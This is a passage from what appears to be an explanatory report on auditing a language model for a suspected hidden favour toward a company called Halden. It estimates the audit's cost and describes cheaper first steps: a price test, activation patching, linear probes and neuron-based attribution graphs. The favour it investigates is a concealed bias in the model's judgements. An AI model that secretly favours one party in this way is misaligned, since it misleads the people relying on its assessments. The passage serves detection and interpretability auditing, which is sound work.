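The work would take one experienced person about two and a half weeks. Reading the graphs of all twenty names on four tasks by hand would alone take 80 to 160 hours, so the researcher has to automate the comparison with most controls.

At an assumed $100 per researcher hour and $3 per GPU hour, the labour in this case costs about $10,000 and the computing about $110. Training a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model would add about $11,500, roughly doubling the total. These figures exclude failed training runs and the time needed to learn the tools.

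### Cheaper first steps

Several tests that take less work could make the full audit unnecessary. The price test based on Chu and Hou's work needs no access to the model's internals. A researcher who has the weights can also try activation patching, which copies the model's internal activity from a control's prompt into the Halden prompt, one layer and position at a time. If replacing the activity at the name in layer 10 removes the favour, for example, then information the favour depends on passes through that point. *Planning or Improvisation?* notes that activation patching works on any model that fits on the available hardware. Patching shows where the relevant information is, but not what it represents.

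A linear probe is useful once the researcher has a specific guess, such as that the model rates Halden's products as better. The researcher could train a probe on bids that differ in quality and name no company, then apply it to identical bids from Halden and the controls. If Halden's bid scores higher, the favour could plausibly come from a general judgement of quality. This might take a day or two, and it doesn't require a transcoder.

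But a good probe score doesn't prove that the model has a component dedicated to what the probe detects. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-token phrases, individual neurons detected the phrases with an average AUROC of 0.988, yet almost none of those neurons responded most strongly to its phrase. LoyalLens's perfect score therefore doesn't prove that there is a dedicated component either.

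Researchers can also build attribution graphs directly from neurons, without training a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for Gemma 3 27B and found interpretable neurons related to distress and apology. Their graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google's public transcoders, but higher scores than graphs from some other transcoders. A neuron graph is a sensible first attempt for a model without a public transcoder, especially since any Halden neuron found this way would at least be part of the model itself.
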